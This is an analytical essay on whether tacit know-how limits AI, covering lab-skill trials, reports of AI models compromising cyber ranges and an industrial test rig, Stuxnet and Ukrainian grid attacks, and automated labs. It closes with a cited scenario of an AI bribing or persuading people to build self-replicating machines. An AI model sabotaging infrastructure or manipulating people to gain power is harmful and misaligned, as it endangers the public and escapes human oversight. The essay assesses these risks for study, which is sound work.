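The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
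|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77, including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, even about people without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

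After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their estimate rose only to 0.7%, so they apparently thought laboratory skill was one obstacle among several.

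These low forecasts for later models make sense if the participants failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, which a better chatbot might not supply. When the forecasters answered, nobody had yet checked how much of the failure came from bad advice.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, all of which they could do on a computer.

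Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original study counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people went on to make the right DNA. The other 44 therefore seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people therefore reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them, or 41%, succeeded, about twice the 21% success rate based on the original count of 56.

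If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who had one, about 25 would have made the right DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed anyway.

The reanalysis is also limited to one task, and it counts only the AI group, so it doesn't show whether AI users made better or worse plans than people with only the internet. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so practical skill was a serious obstacle. But the trial's low success rate overstates that obstacle, because the models also got the choice of pieces wrong, and that was a problem in codified knowledge.

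According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but no one appears to have published one. The main uncertainty is how many people with good plans would still fail in the lab.

### How long bench skills take to learn

Scientists at SecureBio think the term "tacit knowledge" makes laboratory work sound harder to learn than it is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts the skills by how long a newcomer needs to learn them.

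| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual technique, such as measuring liquids or keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that critics lump these skills together and so assume a beginner's clumsiness lasts as long as a lack of expert judgement. Secondary-school students learn basic technique, and American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022. Many procedures also tolerate a fair amount of error.

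In *Tacit Knowledge: The Missing Factor in AI Bio Risk Assessments*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes the opposing view, that biology is learned through apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. People learn by failing repeatedly beside someone who has done the work for years. Even moving liquid from one container to another depends on the angle of the instrument, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. According to Hindustan Times, textbooks alone can't teach someone to tell why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, but language models are helping with this.

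Both sides agree that expert judgement takes years to develop. They disagree about whether beginners need a mentor to learn the other skills, and about how much judgement a harmful project would require. The number of biology graduates doesn't show whether beginners can learn without a mentor, because nearly all of those graduates had teachers. Jia and colleagues also base their estimates on their own laboratory experience, not on measurements of how fast people learn.

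The Active Site trial provides some evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells on their own, although people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. But very few participants completed all three core tasks. They had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four 40-hour weeks. By SecureBio's own estimates, that is enough time to learn manual technique but barely enough to start on the rest. The trial therefore can't distinguish people who needed a mentor from people who only needed a few more months.

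### Software that watches the hand

A mentor can also see what a learner is doing wrong. The chatbots in the trial received only what participants typed or photographed, and a beginner may not realise that anything is worth reporting. Ultrasound software, by contrast, receives the same moving image that an expert would use.

To scan a heart, a person holds a probe against the patient's chest, and tilting it slightly can lose the picture. Guidance software uses the image to estimate how far the probe is from the right position and gives the user directions for sliding or turning it. When the picture is good enough, the software saves it.

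*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang et al., 2021) tested AI guidance with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. After brief training, each nurse scanned the hearts of 30 patients. Expert cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. In *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu et al., 2025), 98.3% of AI-guided lung scans by non-specialists were good enough for diagnosis.

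In both trials, experts scanned the same patients without AI, but no novices scanned without it, so the trials show that guided novices did well but not how much the guidance helped. The nurses also had experience handling patients. The software's maker paid for the heart study. The trials also didn't test whether the nurses could scan later without the software. If they couldn't, the skill had stayed in the equipment, as it does in Collins's turnkey machines.

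Developers can also change the task so that it needs less skill. In a trial by Stringer and colleagues (2024), people with no ultrasound training moved a cheap probe across a pregnant woman's abdomen in set paths, without needing to find a particular view. Software then estimated the age of the pregnancy from the recording. Across 400 women in Zambia and the United States, its average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained specialists using the standard method. Car makers similarly redesigned body panels to need less sealant.

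Ultrasound suits this approach unusually well because the image contains most of what an expert responds to, and the user sees the effect of each movement immediately. In laboratory work, by contrast, a mistake may not show until cells have grown overnight, and the signs of trouble differ between tasks.

The Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk to the volunteers. They found it distracting and mostly went back to written instructions. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. A system trained on recordings of expert technicians using the same equipment might do much better, but someone would first have to make them.

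## Knowledge of a particular site in attacks on infrastructure

An AI that coaches a technician depends on the technician's hands, but one that broke into the computers that run a factory or a power grid would not need anyone's hands, because those computers already control the machines. Sabotage should also take less know-how than production, since the saboteur only has to break something that other people built. If a lack of know-how limits an AI even in sabotage, it probably limits the AI more in production.

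### Getting in and causing damage

Companies use much the same software in their office networks, so breaking into one teaches an attacker a good deal about breaking into the next. Industrial plants differ more. To produce a chosen physical effect, an attacker has to know what the machines will tolerate, what the safety equipment will do, and how the operators will respond when they notice something wrong. Slayton argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so an attacker needs spies on the ground as well as hackers.

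Recent attacks show how much attackers' knowledge varies. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary computer crime, such as ransomware. In one of the few that reached the machinery, an intruder destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the refrigeration system. By contrast, a program called ZionSiphon, aimed at Israeli water plants, had working code for spreading itself, but the part that would affect the water was unfinished. A coding mistake also made the program delete itself.

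The intruder at the food producer evidently knew some refrigeration engineering. Textbooks cover that subject, so a language model would already have much of it. Knowledge of a particular site is harder to get, and the best-documented attack that needed it is Stuxnet.

### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas extremely fast. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

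In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) analysed the worm's code alongside what he could find out about the plant. He concluded that the attackers knew the design and operation of Natanz in depth and could not have learned all of it from the plant's computers and network traffic. He suspects they drew on the people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with doctored equipment.

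Natanz was also an unusual plant. Iran used an old centrifuge design from A.Q. Khan's network, and the machines broke so often that Iranian engineers devised their own ways to keep the plant running despite the failures. Pakistan apparently never needed these workarounds. Someone who had only the original design documents would not have known about them.

The attackers seem to have rehearsed on real machines. In January 2011 William Broad, John Markoff and David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear site, on centrifuges like those at Natanz. In 2012 Sanger reported that the United States had also run tests, on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear programme. These were the same type as Iran's because Khan had supplied both countries. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and neither government has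 confirmed them.

Despite this preparation, Stuxnet had a modest effect on enrichment. Slayton estimates that it set Iran's programme back by less than three months. Langner estimates two years, but agrees that Iran's output of enriched uranium did not fall significantly. Because Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in storage, Langner doubts that destroying every working machine at once would have caused a longer delay. He notes that Pakistan still got its bomb after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in 1981.

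Langner thinks the Stuxnet attackers could have broken far more machines but preferred to wear them out slowly, so that Iran's engineers would lose confidence in their own plant. If he is right, the modest damage is weak evidence of how much damage the attackers knew how to do. But staying hidden for so long also took more knowledge than wrecking the machines would have, so an attacker who didn't care about secrecy would probably need to know less than the Stuxnet attackers did.

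### Who can afford it

Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that computer attacks slightly increase the power stronger states already have over weaker ones, because turning a break-in into a weapon is complicated and has uncertain results. Many commentators thought Stuxnet showed instead that such attacks would let weak states hurt strong ones.

Slayton estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, mainly because they had to gather so much intelligence about the plant. Both sides spent most of their money on skilled people, including nuclear engineers. Her longer article, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, adds that the balance depends heavily on how capable each side's organisations are. This resembles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that bioweapons programmes with all the right experts could still fail through bad management.

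Langner, however, thinks an attacker without the resources of a state could carry out similar attacks on the United States or its allies, because the general approach carries over to other targets even though Stuxnet was built for one. He also expected that people could teach the approach and eventually turn it into algorithms. Langner and Slayton could both be right about cost, because he calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" compared with conventional military force, whereas Slayton compares the attacker's costs with the defender's.

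One operation is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody outside the two governments knows its actual cost. Slayton herself warns that a determined adversary might be willing to pay for such an operation.

### The Ukrainian power cuts

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring it to everyone within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair.

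A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the attackers used a program written specifically for electrical equipment. An analyst at the security company Dragos later concluded that they had also meant to cause lasting physical damage but made mistakes that prevented it. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

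The attacks were serious, but they caused nothing close to the weeks-long blackouts that people had feared. Although the attackers were a well-funded state organisation with plenty of time, they seem to have got important details wrong in 2016. In 2015 the operators' response mattered as much as anything the attackers did. Ukraine's companies had staff who knew how to run the grid by hand. A more automated grid with fewer such people might have taken longer to recover, so a company that replaces experienced workers with automation may also lose some protection against sabotage.

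Neither case settles how much the attackers could have achieved. Russia may have wanted to frighten Ukraine rather than to do as much harm as possible.

### When less knowledge is enough

Slayton says the detailed settings of a system like the one at Natanz are not generally held on computers. This gives less protection to an ordinary modern plant, because companies often keep drawings, manuals, maintenance records and operating procedures on the same networks that intruders enter. Some information is also public. Iran's official photographs of a presidential visit to Natanz showed the control room screens, and Langner used pictures like these to work out how the plant ran.

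Plants are also less distinctive than Natanz was. Many water companies buy the same controllers and pumps from the same suppliers and hire the same contractors to install them. An engineer who knows one such plant can guess much about another, and so could a model trained on the suppliers' manuals.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a site needs to know even less about it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. They also shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

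Such an attacker can also choose its target. Stuxnet's makers had to succeed at Natanz, but someone who wants to disrupt any water plant can try many and keep whichever attempt works. Suppose the chance of success at each plant is only 2%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disrupting at least one plant out of 100 is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

In practice, the figure would be lower, because the first few victims would warn the others. Even so, site-specific knowledge is a much weaker limit on an attacker that doesn't mind which site it hits. But the damage from such attacks is usually temporary, and damaging a waterworks for a few days does not give an AI control over anything it could use.

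### What AI systems did in tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes one range, a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

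AISI also has a simulation called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both failed it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that both got stuck on the ordinary computer network they had to cross first, so their failure did not show that the industrial part was harder. The later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

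Neither simulation had anyone defending it. In December 2026 AISI published results for a tougher network with many of the protections a careful company would use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. Again, no one was watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also had no industrial equipment.

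The consultancy Booz Allen ran the test closest to a real plant. It connected hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers and a robotic arm, to imitate a factory. Help Net Security reports that the AI models met all eight of Booz Allen's attack objectives without any engineering documents, and that for the last objective they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action.

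This weakens the claim that an AI could do nothing at an unfamiliar plant. But moving an arm is a simple goal. An attacker who wanted the arm to spoil products unnoticed for months would need to know what the factory made, which faults its inspectors would catch, and what its staff considered normal. A test factory has no such history to learn. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when companies take the threat seriously.

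Planning seems to be easier for the models than getting every detail right. Frenos, a company that sells security protection, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best produced workable plans about 90% of the time, using information Frenos provided. They sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have.

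An intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude recognised, unprompted, that one system might lead to the utility's operating equipment. The intruder tried to reach that equipment and failed. Dragos, which investigated, found that the AI had made the intruder's work much faster but had invented no new methods against industrial systems.

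AI is greatly reducing the cost of the hackers in Slayton's account and can probably do some of the engineers' work. It is less able to replace a spy inside the plant, unless the spy's information is also on the network.

### Whether documents could replace rehearsal

An AI could read everything in a plant's files in hours, while a team of engineers might take months. It could also compare drawings with maintenance records and find discrepancies. That would save an attacker much of the research before an attack, but the attacker still would not know whether the files were right.

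Files usually describe a plant as its designers intended it. The drawings of the F-1 rocket engine left out adjustments that workers had made by hand, and car workers fix sticking switches without telling anyone. If a plan for precise sabotage depends on 20 separate assumptions about the plant, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 hold is only about 36%. If better reading raises each to 99%, the chance rises to about 82%. A rehearsal on similar equipment can show which assumptions are still wrong in time to change the plan.

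An AI might rehearse in a simulation instead of on a replica. That could be good enough for a well-understood process with standard equipment. A simulation would be less reliable for a plant like Natanz, where the machines were old, fragile and operated in an unusual way, because somebody would have to check it against the real machines. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had a similar problem with their computer programs when they could no longer test weapons.

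The models in AISI's December test got past obstacles by forming and testing hypotheses. This is quick on a computer network, and nobody was there to notice failures during the test. At a working plant, a failed experiment may trip an alarm and bring an engineer to investigate, so the attacker could lose its access before it had learned enough.

An AI attacker could watch quietly and learn how the plant really behaves. Reading fast would help little, because the attacker might have to wait weeks to see how the operators deal with a breakdown, and a plant may restart from cold only once a year. Stuxnet's makers needed this sort of knowledge because they wanted a precise effect that would stay hidden. Those who disrupted the American water utilities may have needed no rehearsal.

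## Whether faster learners avoid the barrier or are only delayed by it

Acquiring most physical know-how, such as how a working plant behaves, takes both thinking and waiting. How much an AI gains by learning faster or better depends on how much of the waiting it can avoid.

### The case for a lasting limit

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023, the journalist Timothy Lee argues that chess has misled people about AI. He points out that a chess program has complete information, so more computing power or better algorithms can always improve it. Inventing a product or running an organisation, he argues, also requires knowledge that can't be computed. Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament. Lee compares an AI to a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks.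 Another 180 would teach her very little, because they mostly repeat what she knows.

Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered across the economy. Since rocket companies know about rockets and chip companies about chips, Lee expects that each will have the best AI in its own field and that no single system could therefore take over the world.

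Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Reed thinks an AI developing its successors inside a data centre would improve more at tests than at real work. On a popular coding benchmark, for example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

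According to Reed, AI companies have plenty of writing about most tasks but no record of anyone doing them. Even a model that needed far fewer examples would have none to learn from. He doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will buy until someone offers it to them.

Neither Lee nor Reed argues that the barrier is permanent. Lee thinks AI may well surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks eventually, and Reed expects superintelligence once companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected the results. Their best examples also concern other people's choices rather than physical processes. The right temperature for treating a metal part doesn't depend on whether anyone has measured it, and a part that cracks has failed regardless of how a grader scored it.

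Lee adds that trial and error needs human help, and that people won't help unless they understand the task and its purpose. The second claim seems too strong, because most of the workers who separated uranium at Oak Ridge during the Second World War did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

### The case that know-how is only data

The opposite view is that know-how is tacit only because people are bad at reporting what they notice. If instruments record what an expert responds to and what the expert then does, a learner can learn from the recordings without an explanation, as GPT-4o did from the tutors' conversations.

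A better learner might also need less data. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a page of answers to common questions about AI, argues that theory can partly replace experiment, so a much more intelligent AI could need fewer experiments than people did to make the same advance. With the TEA laser, for example, someone who had calculated the effect of every wire might have realised that the top lead had to be short, without visiting another laboratory.

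Better instruments can have the same effect. Researchers at the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, know what they put in a furnace and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that they are installing a furnace that will track the reactions as they occur. One run could then rule out explanations that would otherwise take several runs to test.

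This argument explains how a learner could get more from each observation, but not how it would obtain observations that nobody has made, which is Reed's main point.

### Counting the feedback cycles

A simple model helps to show what each side is claiming. A feedback cycle is one round of acting on the world, seeing the result and correcting. If a project needs n cycles one after another, and each takes h days of thinking and p days of physical work and waiting, the total time is

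T = n(h + p)

Suppose a human team needs 200 cycles, each with 10 days of thinking and 20 days of physical time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much each improvement would help.

| Learner | Cycles | Thinking days per cycle | Physical days per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 years |
| Instant thinker | 200 | 0 | 20 | 11 years |
| Instant thinker that needs a fifth of the cycles | 40 | 0 | 20 | About 2 years |
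| The same, with experiments four times as fast | 40 | 0 | 5 | About 7 months |

Thinking infinitely fast saves only a third of the time here. Needing fewer cycles saves much more.

The two advantages are connected, however, because faster thought could reduce n as well as h. A team under pressure does the first reasonable experiment it thinks of. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster could spend the equivalent of years on each result, compare thousands of possible next experiments, and choose the most informative. Nobody knows how much n would fall, and the answer surely differs between a well-understood machine and a new kind of living cell.

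Parallel trials also reduce n, if no trial depends on the result of another. With enough staff and equipment, Edison could have tested all 1,600 materials in one round. But suppose a process involves four decisions, each with ten options, and the options for one can't be compared until the previous decision is settled. Testing one option at a time takes up to 40 rounds, and testing ten at a time takes four. Finishing in a single round would require testing all 10,000 combinations. Parallel trials therefore save time but use more materials and equipment, and the amount needed can rise very quickly.

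Copies of an AI can share what one of them learns, which human workers cannot do. This spares the other copies from learning it again, though it does little to speed up the first. Suppose mastering a process takes 200 cycles at each plant, of which 150 yield lessons that apply everywhere and 50 yield lessons specific to the site. Once the copy at one plant has learned the general lessons, copies at later plants need only the 50 site-specific cycles. At 20 days per cycle, that takes 2.7 years instead of 11. Copies at different plants could also divide up the general lessons if these can be learned in any order. But if one copy draws the wrong conclusion about a machine and shares it, the copies at every plant will make the same mistake.

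Physical time is the hardest term to reduce, though people can do it, as Checkhov did with quicker trial runs. In synthetic biology, where scientists engineer living things, one project can need hundreds of cycles over months or years, according to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*. Two hundred cycles in two years would take under four days each, which is much quicker than in the example. A coating that has to last ten years is at the other extreme, with very long cycles.

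In this model, tacit knowledge is a minor obstacle only if the AI needs few experiments or can run each one quickly. An AI with a month to finish has time for only one 20-day experiment, even if it thinks instantly, but it has time for 30 one-day experiments. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers pick one specific technology, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate how long the technology would take to develop. That would be more useful than arguing about know-how in general, because the number and length of the experiments vary so much between technologies.

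### Practice in simulation

A simulator replaces physical time with computing time. In one of the best-known attempts to teach a manual skill this way, presented in 2018, OpenAI trained the controller for a robot hand called Dactyl entirely in simulation. The controller gathered about 100 years of experience in some 50 hours, and the real hand could then turn a block to show a chosen face.

The engineers knew their simulator got details such as friction wrong, so during training they randomly varied the friction, the size and weight of the block, and many other properties. A controller that could handle all these variations had a good chance of handling the real hand too. A controller trained without them barely worked outside the simulator.

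In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. A conventional algorithm worked out the moves, so the hand only had to make them without dropping the cube. It completed 60% of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the hardest ones. The system learned much less efficiently than a person does, and simulation made up for this by allowing an enormous number of attempts, but the result was still unreliable.

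Random variation works when engineers know roughly what might differ between the simulator and the world, but it can't prepare a robot for something nobody thought to include. A simulator built from what the original Fogbank workers knew would have left out the essential impurity. Simulating the chemistry from basic physics might in principle have revealed it, but such calculations require far too much computation for most large systems, so engineers use approximations that somebody has to check against measurements.

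Suppose a simulator could replace 90% of the 200 cycles. A learner that needed no time to think would then need 20 real cycles, or about 13 months. But if half of the 180 simulated lessons were wrong and had to be learned again on real equipment, the total would rise to 110 real cycles, or six years. The time saved therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy as much as on its speed, and an AI can only check that accuracy by doing some of the real experiments.

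Simulation is most useful for combining parts that people have already studied. For example, engineers simulate a transistor in detail, then treat it as a standard component when they simulate a whole circuit. Much tacit knowledge concerns details that nobody has studied, so simulation is less useful there.

### Laboratories designed for machines

An AI can also change the work so that the skill isn't needed, as car makers have done. AutoDNA, a laboratory that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, takes this approach to experiments with DNA. A person types a request, and a team of AI agents searches the literature, chooses the chemicals, plans the procedure, writes code for the instruments, and adjusts the plan as results come in. Robotic arms move samples between more than 20 kinds of instrument.

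According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the researchers gave the AI a plain-language description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to operate it. The hardware handles tiny volumes of liquid and positions things to within thousandths of a millimetre. The AI therefore doesn't have to learn the hand movements that took students so long to learn in the Active Site trial.

The same work would be much harder for general-purpose robots. In *AutoBio*, Lan (2026) tested leading robot models in a simulated biology laboratory and found significant gaps in precise handling, interpreting camera images and following instructions. Good written instructions aren't enough. Jiang (2026), who helped develop the AI system ProtoPilot, stresses that an experiment's purpose, quantities, equipment limits and results must stay consistent from the first plan to the physical work.

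AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). It also ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, but that speedup comes from running several protocols together, so single experiments did not necessarily finish sooner. In another test, the system used 11,382 machine operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without errors.

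People still restocked the chemicals and maintained the instruments. Nakamura (2026) points out in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the researchers showed AutoDNA could run particular experiments in a prepared facility, not that it could do every kind of research. Preparing the facility also took know-how, which the researchers had to supply in advance.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have published more detail about a similar project. They wanted to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, which is done by mixing the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and other ingredients. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that after six rounds the cost had fallen to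 $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method.

The six rounds took six months. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, so incubation took only about five days in total if each round's plates incubated together. Most of the time must have gone on preparing materials, running hundreds of plates and improving the process. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. A larger and better-organised laboratory could probably have gone faster still, so the speed of the reactions wasn't what limited this project.

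The GPT-5 protein synthesis project did not show that an AI needs fewer trials. It tested more than 29,000 mixtures, while the earlier record had taken 1,231 (Buntz 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). The advantage was that the laboratory could test thousands at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, such a laboratory can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens.

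GPT-5 also seems to have made some good guesses. Before the researchers let it read the earlier team's paper, it suggested replacing an expensive set of ingredients with a cheaper one, the same substitution that produced much of that team's saving. But the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got the paper, internet access and tools for analysing data. Ginkgo's staff also supplied better DNA and bacterial extract at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the earlier record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

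Besides loading the machines, the staff chose the problem, set the limits on what GPT-5 could try and wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. In the first round, GPT-5 detected large differences between the results of repeated tests of the same mixture. The staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several of them so that the machines could dispense them accurately. A newcomer would struggle to do this kind of bench work from a manual.

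The finished recipe also did not carry over reliably to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, a standard test detected only six, and a second test detected nine.

Other automated laboratories have had similar problems. The A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but when a rack jams at night, the robots often have to wait for a graduate student to log in. The team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. Producing results quickly also helps little if they are misread. Scientific American also recounts that the laboratory's scientists had to correct a 2023 paper about its discoveries after outsiders questioned whether the materials were really new.

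### Directing workers and then robots

An AI would need more than a laboratory to make things in quantity. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought and call a rough research note, describes how AI might expand production. At first AI would direct human workers. Later, robot factories would build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines might copy themselves even faster.

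In the first stage, workers could wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI watch them and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from making workers more productive, three from running firms better, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

The evidence on know-how suggests that this is optimistic. The former office workers would be beginners, and AI has had mixed results helping beginners with laboratory work. The factor of three comes from the gap between the best firms and the average. An AI adviser in every factory would do roughly what the Soviet trainers did in China, and their training did not come close to tripling output. A competitive firm with an adviser that is always available might do much better than a Chinese steel plant in the 1960s, but a threefold gain would be extraordinary.

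Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robot factories would take to double the number of robots. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to about one year because an AI could manage production better. They also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for new factories, they put the doubling time at between one and two years. Their appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years".

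Growth should then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots then grows 512-fold in a little over five years. If the first three doublings take three years each, the same growth takes almost 16 years. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast, but these examples show only that such speeds are physically possible, not how to reach them with robots.

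Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. The data come from the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. If half the output went to people instead of being reinvested, it would double every 20 months.

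Starting from today's economy would take longer, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. So even on his assumptions, an AI would not acquire a large industrial base within months.

Both estimates start once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they leave out the time machines need to acquire the know-how. The tables record how much steel and electricity an aircraft maker buys, but not what its mechanics know.

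Binder thinks the assumption is reasonable because an AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at real-time control and predicting how objects move. He also notes that people have farmed and welded with artificial hands made of two rigid hooks and no sense of touch. This shows that simple hands can be good enough, which is a good reply to Brooks, who thinks robots need something like human touch. But a welder with a hook still has a human brain, usually with years of experience handling things, so the example doesn't show that simple hands are easy to control.

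Binder also argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because the people doing the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This works if the remaining task is easy to learn. If it is polishing mirrors for EUV machines, former drivers and accountants would take years to become much help. Binder could answer that the economy would have a very strong incentive to automate that task or design it away.

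### Designing nanomachines without experiments

Some people think a superintelligent AI could skip almost all of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, has described a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture would produce tiny machines that could build further machines. *Contra EY* quotes this passage to dispute it. In terms of the model, Yudkowsky is claiming that n could be close to one.

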